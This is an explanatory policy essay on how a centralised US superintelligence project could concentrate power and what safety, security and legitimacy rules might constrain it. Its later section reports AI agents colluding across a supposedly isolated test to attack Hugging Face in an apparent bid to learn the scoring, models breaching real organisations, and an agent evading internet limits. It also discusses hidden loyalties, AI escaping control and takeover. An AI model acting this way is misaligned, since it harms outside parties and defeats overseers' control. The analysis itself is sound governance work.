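Voters could also lose power while elections continue. In one scenario Hadshar described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone reads and believes.

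Governments have a practical reason to look after their citizens, whose work provides most tax revenue. If a few AI companies, or a state project, produced most government revenue instead, that reason would weaken. Oil states offer a rough comparison. Several autocracies rely on oil money and tax their people little, but Norway is also rich in oil and firmly democratic. This suggests the danger depends heavily on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives.

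The profile by 80,000 Hours includes an invented scenario that combines these pressures. In 2029 a company called Apex automates AI research, and the American government, afraid of China, places all AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives steer almost every decision through their systems' advice.

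The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it shows why counting seats is a poor way to measure power in such a body. Apex never has a majority, but the other six members can only get information that has passed through its systems.

80,000 Hours also lists trends that could keep power dispersed. An intelligence explosion might stall, letting slower companies catch up. Cheaper methods might make equally good models widely available, and AI might help citizens follow what their governments are doing. If these trends prevail, ordinary institutions may adapt in time.

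If they don't, the result could last much longer than past tyrannies. Dictators have always had to worry that their supporters would turn on them, and all dictators die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and that it might store its values and copy them like a file. This weakens the common argument that dictatorship is less to be feared than extinction because people can recover from a dictatorship.

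### The first project as a world government

A large enough advantage would extend the project's power beyond its own country. In a Forethought note, MacAskill and Hadshar describe how the first project to build AGI could become a world government. They assume that engineers have learned to make AGI follow instructions, which would by default give the project's board final authority. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could react.

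In one scenario, presented as speculative, a project automates more than 99 percent of the economy, rapidly raises its own army, and disarms other powers without bloodshed. For a time, the project determines what happens to the rest of the world. Others regain power only if the project chooses to hand it back, for instance by publishing its model weights.

They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government starts out far stronger, can monitor it and can take it over. A state project has no such authority above it, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until the state shared its model's weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain this way, since it could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong rivals outside.

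Supporters of a joint project face a trade-off, because each ally that joins can check the project from within but no longer from outside. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer the coalition, since the other members could oppose a member whose government became authoritarian. This argument is persuasive as long as the others can act, but their shutdown switches and shares of the key might not survive a determined seizure of the data centres.

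They also prefer a coalition of democracies to a body that represents the whole world. One reason is that the United States would probably not give up so much power. Another is a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to take part in a joint project. The difference is real, but survey answers are weak evidence of how governments would vote on a board, and nearly a third is still not reassuring.

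Their argument about numbers is more questionable. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion people is only about a tenfold one. They conclude that most of the moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. By the same measure, however, moving from one ruler to a committee of ten would count for as much as including the more than seven billion people left out, who would have good reason to reject that measure.

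MacAskill and Hadshar think these points should carry some weight, but they leave open what would be best overall. If the intelligence explosion turned out to be small, the first project would be a large public programme with competitors, and its board would have no claim to run the world.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Most proposed safeguards are meant to replace the check once provided by people who could refuse to cooperate. 80,000 Hours warns that ambitious leaders might remove such safeguards when they became inconvenient, so each one is effective only to the extent that it is hard to remove.

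| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What would make removal harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Whoever directs its training; a government that changes the law | Changes need approval from more than one branch of government |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Managers who restrict access; a president who cancels clearances | Auditors report to Congress and hold legal rights of access |
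| Shared access to strong models | The project's board; officials with power over exports | Other institutions hold their own copies and chips |
| Oversight by legislature and courts | A majority in Congress; a president whose staff ignore the courts | Human officials still run the agencies that enforce rulings |
| Limits on military use | The defence secretary or president, if the limit is only policy | Congress writes the limit into law |

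An AI that refuses unlawful orders could help prevent a coup, as soldiers can by refusing to shoot. It could be more reliable than soldiers in one way, because every copy would refuse, while some soldiers might obey. But one retraining could change every copy at once. A leader might also declare an emergency or pack the courts to make the order lawful. And a system that refuses too readily could misread the law during a war, or block an elected government from carrying out a legitimate policy. Developers could limit these errors by reserving refusal for plain cases, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters or help cancel an election.

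Banerjee and Aarne describe four defences against hidden loyalties in AI models: securing the systems used for training, checking the training data, testing and inspecting the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They say all four are "significantly underdeveloped". Still, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that hidden loyalties should be easier to catch than an AI's own hidden goals. Few people are in a position to plant a hidden loyalty, so auditors have few suspects to investigate and need to catch each one only once. Different companies' models are also unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person or group, so one company's model can help check another's.

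A merger would remove that last advantage and change who does the checking. Banerjee and Aarne want American intelligence agencies to test developers' security and share warnings about threats, which makes sense against foreign spies and careless companies. But if the president were the one planting the loyalty, those agencies would be working for the person they needed to investigate. An audit of a state project therefore needs auditors whom the executive cannot dismiss, using tools that the project did not build.

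**Shared access.** Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. In an intelligence explosion, a fixed ratio would limit the developer's lead better than a fixed delay. If progress sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress, but the ratio would stay the same. Rivals would still need enough chips to run the models they bought, and each copy of the weights would give thieves another target, which would reduce the security that a single project was meant to provide.

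Legislatures, courts and perhaps opposition parties could also have access to the AI. Access through an online service gives much less protection than it seems to, because a president could cut off Congress as abruptly as the Fable 5 directive cut off Anthropic's customers. Congress would need its own copy on its own machines, and engineers who could run it, before a crisis began.

**Oversight by legislature and courts.** Fisher thinks laws alone will not be enough to control an executive branch equipped with superintelligence. He wants legislators and judges to use AI to expand their oversight, with humans still in charge, so that a small congressional staff could follow what an automated agency was doing. He proposes designing the system on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

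President Truman's seizure of the steel mills shows the limits of court rulings on their own. Truman gave the mills back when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Had he refused, his officials would have had to decide whether to keep running them illegally. A president whose agencies ran on obedient AI would not have to worry about officials hesitating. Congress would be in a better position to check the project if it had to approve the project's funding regularly, but a project that earned large revenues might stop needing that funding.

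**Limits on military use.** Governments could bar a superintelligence project from commanding weapons, buy military AI from several suppliers, or keep enough human units to overpower AI-controlled ones. Competition with other armed forces will make all of these limits harder to maintain. Anthropic's contractual terms limited autonomous weapons and surveillance, but the Pentagon turned to a supplier with looser terms.

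International agreements may not help much either. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military operations guards against machines acting alone, but it would not stop a coup ordered by a human. Protection against coups comes from needing the consent of many people. A president commanding a robotic army would not need that consent and would still be complying with the agreement.

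All five safeguards work best before the project gains an overwhelming advantage. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no convincing plan for stopping a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. It would therefore be sensible to put the outside copies, auditors and legal limits in place before the project starts automating its own research.

### Would companies be safer?

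Leaving superintelligence to private companies would concentrate power too. Forethought's note on world government points out that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it. By default, either the chief executive or the company's formal governance would control its AGI, and a chief executive with superintelligent help might outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept its authority, the largest shareholders would be in charge, and they are a tiny fraction of the public. Democratic governments have far more experience of limiting power.

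Governments also have armies, police and prisons, which companies lack. If an AI company abused its position, the state would have the power and legal right to stop it, at least until the company's AI had taken over much of the state's work. No domestic institution would be stronger than a government that abused its own project. On this point the argument favours private ownership under close state oversight, but that argument weakens the longer the state waits to inspect the laboratories or the more it relies on one of them.

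Competition between companies is an imperfect safeguard, because several companies can collude, or an intelligence explosion can leave one of them far ahead. Measures to prevent this, such as forced sales of model weights, need a regulator strong enough to impose them. A system of competing companies therefore also depends on the state, but as a regulator that doesn't own any of them. Handing the companies to the state would end that separation, and so would giving their executives seats on a government council, as in the Apex scenario.

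MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that if a private company gets close to AGI, the government will step in, probably in haste and without allies. If they are right, the realistic alternatives are a state project with safeguards planned over years and one that officials improvise in a few weeks. This is the best argument for designing a state project, even if one hopes never to use the design.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest two compromises between these extremes. A central project could do only the expensive initial training and the safety tests, then give several private companies models close to the frontier to adapt and sell. Alternatively, companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. The first option would leave a single organisation holding the strongest model, with the dangers that brings. The second would leave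 companies free to compete and to sue the government, but the central body would hold the kind of power that the Commerce Department improvised over Fable 5. Whether it used that power only against the president's critics would depend on whether it had to publish its reasons and whether judges could overrule it.

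## What rules would keep the project safe?

A superintelligence project with honest leaders could still end in disaster if its AI escaped control or a foreign intelligence service copied the weights. Rules against these two dangers can conflict, because secrecy that protects against spies also excludes scientists who might notice a mistake.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, drew up rules for a project that the US government controls directly. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, borrowed from nuclear regulation and other dangerous industries, and took no position on whether the government should start such a project. She announces four priorities for its leaders but sets out only three:

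- They should keep assessing how hard alignment is, meaning the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. If methods for reducing deception keep working as models grow, the problem may be manageable. If they keep failing, the project should find out before it builds something it cannot control.
- They should keep the option of abandoning the race if the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely in time.
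- They should plan from the start for what comes after AGI, including how to use an advantage without violence while leaving rivals their sovereignty. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

The second priority is the hardest to reconcile with the usual reason for starting a project. If Congress funded a programme to race for AGI, as the US-China commission recommended, its managers would have to be willing to tell Congress that the race was a mistake.

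### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse then proposes seven features:

1. Information escalation: technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff who objected to a decision could take the dispute to a panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous.
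2. Pause protocols: the project would define risks that require it to stop, let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, and resume only after making a case that it was safe.
3. Board oversight: Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid new training runs and uses of a model.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team would check that the project followed its own rules, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
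5. A geopolitics division: this office would track rivals' progress and prepare plans for five crises, namely an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, theft of the weights, and a coup inside the project.
6. A verification project: a national laboratory, such as Sandia in New Mexico, would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into the chips.
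7. An automated research plan: the board would approve limits on how much authority AI researchers could have and how far they could speed up the work.

The details matter most for reporting and pauses. Developers already run safety tests when effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows by a certain factor. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI had set this factor at two, Anthropic at four and Google DeepMind at six. Over a thousandfold increase, those rules would trigger nine, four and three rounds of tests. An unexpected ability could appear between rounds, so she also wants reports whenever a model shows a listed ability.

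An employee worried about a training run could halt it by contacting just one designated colleague, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt within about an hour. Increasingly senior people would have to approve each extension, and the board would have the final say. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop the production line.

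A saboteur or a nervous employee could misuse the power to stop training. Honest mistakes would probably waste little time. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 people each wrongly stopped training for an hour once every five years, the project would lose 200 hours a year, or a little over 2 percent of its time. A saboteur could stop training more often but would soon attract attention. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker alternative in which staff can only request a pause, but this would be too slow if an AI could escape within minutes.

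The strictest rule would require technical teams to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Teams would have to present one before and after the main training run, before using the model inside the project, and each time they gave the model more access, such as a connection to the internet. The board would need more than a simple majority to let the work continue. The burden of proof would therefore lie with those who wanted to proceed, as it does in nuclear power, where American regulators require a reactor's designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

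Nobody can produce a comparable figure for an advanced AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that complete safety cases are not yet possible for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause. She thinks its leaders should accept that delay and prepare for it. A project founded to beat China would be under pressure not to pause.

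Automated research would add to the pressure. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, human reviewers would have at least 30 times as much work to check. A board that took two weeks to decide would hold up nearly 14 months' worth of ordinary progress. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up, so that people can keep pace with the research they supervise.

### Saunders's principles

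William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on its Alignment and Superalignment teams. He wrote *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) for anyone in the race, whether they work for a company or a government. In it, he asks what rules would have helped a Manhattan Project physicist act well even if biased or misinformed. Most of his eight principles have a counterpart in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan.

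| Saunders's principle | Closest rule in Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|
| Seek the broadest legitimate authority for risky decisions | A board with powers from Congress |
| Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit | Safety cases |
| Have an exit strategy from the race | Pause thresholds and the option to stop |
| Keep accurate intelligence about rivals | The geopolitics division |
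| Weigh the harm of a rival winning against the risks of racing | No direct equivalent |
| Seriously try alternatives to racing | The verification project and plans for diplomacy |
| Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account | Audits and board oversight |
| Notice when you cannot uphold your own principles | A dissent process and protection for whistleblowers |

Hastings-Woodhouse and Saunders disagree about what counts as safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse would set a maximum level of risk and stop the project if it could not show that it was below that level. Saunders would prefer such a limit, but he doubts that anyone will understand the systems well enough to prove that the project meets it. He expects to fall back on comparing risks with benefits, with independent reviewers and a wide margin for error. He might accept benefits ten times larger than the risks,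 but not benefits only slightly larger.

This leaves room for a dangerous argument, because officials who think China would use superintelligence to dominate the world can claim an almost unlimited benefit from building it first. Saunders's fifth principle is meant to guard against this. He admits that he fears an authoritarian state with superintelligence, but he is more afraid of a race in which both sides cut corners.

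He also ranks the evidence that developers might offer. The best would be a mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible, followed by a solid theory of how the technology works. Extensive tests that fail to bring out dangerous behaviour rank lower. Near the bottom is a patch to a system that behaved dangerously for reasons its developers don't understand. He considers this unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, since nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

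The two also differ on who should decide. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts on the board, but would have them decide only questions of safety and leave strategy to politicians. Saunders wants Congress to be informed and, ideally, the public and other countries to be consulted, because everyone would bear the risk. The expert board could judge a safety case better, but it would have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept.

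His last principle is that individuals who see bad decisions go uncorrected and cannot find a way to hold the leaders accountable should probably leave. Someone who resigned from a secret government project would still have to keep its secrets, so resigning would protect that person's conscience more than it would protect the public.

### Security findings from the Gladstone investigation

Neither list includes much about keeping out spies and saboteurs, which is the focus of *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces veterans, intelligence professionals, data-centre executives, constitutional lawyers and staff at the leading AI laboratories. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators.

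One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the data centre. The head of security at the site, which is worth about $2 billion, said repairs would take at least six months. Protecting against the attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The published report omits how the attack would work. Other weaknesses would be harder to fix, because the strongest protection against theft has to be part of a building's design. An AI security expert told the Harrises that even the second-highest security level in a widely used ranking would take 18 months to two years to reach.

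The supply chain would take even longer to secure. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts, and one company in Taiwan makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers even when the servers are off. A foreign intelligence service that tampered with any of these parts could spy on the project or sabotage it. Harris and Harris recommend making as many of the parts as possible in the United States, but they say this would take years.

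People are harder to protect than buildings. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, many of them in China, where the security services can pressure their relatives. A researcher could also explain some of the most valuable ideas in a ten-minute conversation, without copying a file. The Harrises recommend intensive vetting, continuous monitoring, and remote sites far from cities. They acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI and that these measures would slow the work. Treating a researcher's ancestry as evidence of disloyalty would be unjust and would drive away people the project needs.

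The Harrises' findings on the chain of command are as much about bad information as about ambition. Government officials told them that laboratories' policy teams filter what the government hears, and many researchers said their employers would not let them raise concerns directly. The Harrises want the project's overseers to talk to researchers constantly. Several leaders, each responsible for a different aspect of the project, would have to approve major training decisions, and a full-time official for AI control would report to the project's top leadership. Once models became very persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use them alone.

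Twelve current or former laboratory researchers gave the Harrises their estimates of the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Most answers fell between 10 and 80 percent. These estimates are opinions, and twelve people are too few to represent the field. Still, Saunders thinks a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the world is probably too high a risk, and 10 percent is 100 times that.

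The investigation's boldest claim, that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, is also its weakest. It rests mainly on the judgement of unnamed insiders and former officials, some of whom have spent their careers looking for spies. Harris and Harris cite public cases of Chinese espionage against American technology companies, but these cases do not prove that every laboratory was penetrated. They have no specific information about which Chinese companies received stolen research. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model, but he did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them. The data-centre finding is stronger because the team inspected the site, although nobody tested the attack.

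The Harrises also argue that defences alone would not be enough, so the project would need to disrupt rival projects from its first day. They differ most from Hastings-Woodhouse on this point. Both support research on chips that could verify an international agreement, but she wants diplomacy ready as an alternative to racing, while the Harrises say that none of the security professionals they interviewed takes cooperation with China seriously. If it worked, sabotage would protect the American lead, but it would make an agreement less likely when the project most needed one.

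### Secrecy against openness

Security people want as few outsiders as possible to know about the project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, thinks this secrecy would make disaster more likely. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), he guesses that companies already announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown.

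A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to believe, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AGI that lacks the goals its developers intended, run by people who believe it has them. If the AGI did work as intended, the same small group would hold unprecedented power.

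He once opposed openness because he thought news of each advance would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can either way, and that China will learn of the advances even if they are kept secret. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Kokotajlo does not want developers to publish their weights. He proposes that they commit to the following:

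- They would promise not to train AGI in secret.
- Once their models reached a set score on certain tests, they would publish the abilities of their best internal systems.
- They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they were still using internally.
- They would publish a safety case, keep it up to date, and let their own employees criticise it in public without prior approval.

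He thinks these commitments would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into finding faults. The same few people would still make the decisions, but informed critics would be able to see what they decided. He admits that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, and he is less sure of the particular measures than of the argument for openness.

The case for secrecy depends on how much a rival could learn. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called Chinese theft of an American company's model weights "quite plausible". Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times more efficient, which could save a competitor billions of dollars. Kokotajlo's answer, that Beijing will already know most of it, is strongest for a state with excellent spies and weaker for a smaller country or a company that could learn from a public announcement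 that a particular approach had succeeded.

The project could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing results and keeping methods secret. A list of what a model can do, a record of accidents and the project's reasons for continuing would be far more useful to the public than to rival engineers. Some conflict would remain, because a convincing safety case may have to explain how the developers trained the model.

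Outside access is the harder problem. The Harrises want the weights on a completely isolated network, and a model on such a network cannot serve 10,000 researchers over the internet. If even one in 1,000 of those researchers worked for a foreign intelligence service, ten spies would have access. The project could instead bring a few hundred vetted scientists to a secure site. That would be safer but would lose most of the extra research help that Kokotajlo wants. The project could also open each model to outsiders only after a newer one replaced it, but then no outsider would be studying the most dangerous system.

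Saunders wants anyone who justifies secrecy by the danger of leaks to describe a specific threat, based on current intelligence. He does not accept that this danger should settle every argument. Officials could also consult Congress and the public in advance about hypothetical situations, without revealing how close the project was to any of them.

### Could today's developers meet these rules?

OpenAI's early safety policy shows how hard it is for a company to bind itself. Saunders recalls that the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, which ranks models by how dangerous they are, left open whether the company would release a model at the highest level, "Critical". A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After Saunders and several colleagues objected, OpenAI promised not to release models in the top two levels unless it first reduced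 the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

Competition weakens such promises. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that Anthropic's policy let the company relax its safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

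Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

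Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

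OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

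These pauses are evidence against the view that companies will never stop for safety. But each company stopped after its agents had reached outside systems, and each decided for itself when to restart. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would have required the developers to get the board's approval before giving the agents that much freedom, and again before resuming. OpenAI also took a week to identify its own agents, which is slow compared with her model for emergency reports, an American government system whose drills aim to deliver an urgent warning in under ten minutes.

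Outside evaluation has progressed the most. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The voluntary Accord of 29 September adds an external auditor and a board committee on safety. An evaluator who can inspect a model but not stop it has roughly the role of the physicists who advised the committee on using the atomic bomb. The physicists had no vote, and the government did not have to follow their advice.

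### Would a government do better?

A government would have clear advantages in moving information quickly. CRITIC, an emergency system that Hastings-Woodhouse admires, began in 1959 and in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The US government has handled dissent less well. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. It never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. OpenAI's record is not much better, since it once threatened departing employees with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised the company. Whistleblowers in a government project or a private company would need a legal right to take their concerns to someone outside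 the chain of command.

Pausing should be easier for a single national project in one respect, because it could adopt one set of thresholds without fearing that a domestic competitor would ignore them. The Manhattan Project took seriously the danger that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. A commenter on Saunders's essay points out that Enrico Fermi and others were still checking the calculations up to the day of the test, which suggests that the matter was less settled than people often say. But the project continued after the threat of a German bomb, its original reason, had disappeared. In 2026, by contrast, private companies stopped work without the government telling them to.

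State programmes have their best record in independent approval. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet its standards. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half-century, and has since lost only one, the *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE had not certified. This is evidence that a government can enforce safety cases, but submarines were a well-understood technology, so it is not evidence that anyone can write a good safety case for superintelligence.

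The powers of the approving body matter too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for commercial reactors, while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only make recommendations about the government's own weapons plants. The American state has therefore been stricter with private nuclear operators than with itself. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would need the power to make binding rules for the government's own project.

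Government auditors can demand documents and report to Congress, which a company's own auditors cannot do. They would still depend on honest estimates of risk. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers had put it nearer one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. Engineers had also warned against launching *Challenger* because of the cold, and managers overruled them. This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for risk estimators who have no part in deciding whether to proceed, whoever owns the project.

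Companies cannot really compete with governments on intelligence and verification because they have no spies and cannot sign treaties. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions, even though their governments were still rivals. But a government can misread its rivals or ignore good information, as the United States did with Germany's atomic bomb program and the missile gap. The project's intelligence officers should therefore work separately from its builders, who have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

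A government would probably be better at protecting secrets and worse at running the research. Most of the energy, defence and national-security specialists the Harrises consulted, including some inside the government, did not think it could manage frontier AI day to day. The Harrises would limit officials to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command.

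No state programme offers a good precedent for limiting automated research, but Los Alamos shows how researchers can get used to danger. In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation while stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core by hand. Nine months later Louis Slotin received a fatal dose from the same core while using a screwdriver to keep two halves of a metal shell apart. The laboratory moved such experiments to remote control only after the second accident. Both men were experts, and their colleagues knew that the work was dangerous. Researchers who watch an AI system speed up their work every week could become just as comfortable with the danger, so the board would need to set its limits before the speed-up began.

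## What would make the project fair and legitimate?

Safety rules reduce the chance of a disaster, but they do not determine who has the right to impose the remaining risk. A few hundred officials and engineers could follow all of Hastings-Woodhouse's rules and still choose to expose eight billion people to danger. Whether that is fair depends on who authorised the project, whose values the system follows and who gains if it works.

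### What is owed to people who bear the risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, tried to describe a good path to superintelligence without first choosing a theory of justice. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the views people already hold. For example, someone who thinks rich countries owe poor ones very little should still want them to give more once giving costs almost nothing. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives people a direction from wherever they start, like the arrows on a wind map.

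They arrive at twelve requirements, several of which concern safety and order. These bear most directly on fairness:

- Everyone alive at the time should get some share of the benefits, because everyone bears some of the risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.
- The future should satisfy any widely acceptable wish that would use up only a tiny fraction of its wealth, such as a basic income for everybody. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.
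- The change should not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than it has to.
- Nobody should mistreat AI systems that may be able to suffer, and governments should control the creation of new digital people, partly because copies with votes could swamp an election.

The list also includes the capacity to make decisions quickly and carry them out worldwide, which is hard to combine with asking the world's permission. Bostrom and colleagues do not rank the requirements and leave concrete plans to others. An official who wants to move quickly and a critic who objects could both cite the list, so it is most useful for catching plans that ignore a requirement completely.

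### Who authorises the project?

In a democracy, the legislature is the obvious source of legitimacy. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) proposed that Congress pass an AGI Development Act with ethical and safety standards, and that a national agency build AGI. A special tax on technology companies could fund the agency, and a coalition of democracies would agree on common standards. Leader wrote a month after OpenAI's board crisis, which he saw as evidence that private companies should not lead this work.

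A single vote at the start would give the project only weak authority, because members of Congress would be approving a system whose abilities nobody could yet describe. A stronger law would authorise one stage at a time, set a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe, and expire unless Congress renewed it before each training run much larger than the last. Legislators might still renew it out of habit, as they have renewed the Defense Production Act dozens of times.

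Bostrom and colleagues point out that a sufficiently persuasive AI might get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own. By that standard, a government that used its own system to campaign for the project would not have the public's consent even if it won the vote. The most important votes should therefore take place before an AI that persuasive exists.

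People in other countries would have no vote in a national project, and little say in most joint ones. The nine founding countries in the Intelsat design have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. Forethought concedes that this group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", and accepts it because the likely alternative is one country deciding alone.

People can have a claim against a state even if they have no vote in it. In the 1930s, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that seriously injures another. Canada paid compensation. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal could measure the damage afterwards. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence might leave nobody to compensate, so the principle would have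 to apply before any harm occurred, through a limit on the risk and an agreed share of the benefits.

### What American voters tell pollsters

Four recent polls give some idea of what the American public would authorise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published two, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and *AI Principles* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording of a third. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the fourth, a Data for Progress poll on the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

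| Poll | Sample and date | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, 19–20 February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, "with strong public support" | 69% agreed, 9% disagreed |
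| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Whether companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can show they can control them | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
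| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Pausing advanced AI temporarily and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Support for the temporary ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose guardrails instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than calling for a ban. The Data for Progress result may be similarly fragile, since the reported question offered no milder alternative. The June poll also relied on people who volunteer for online surveys, so its stated 4.2-point margin of error probably understates the uncertainty.

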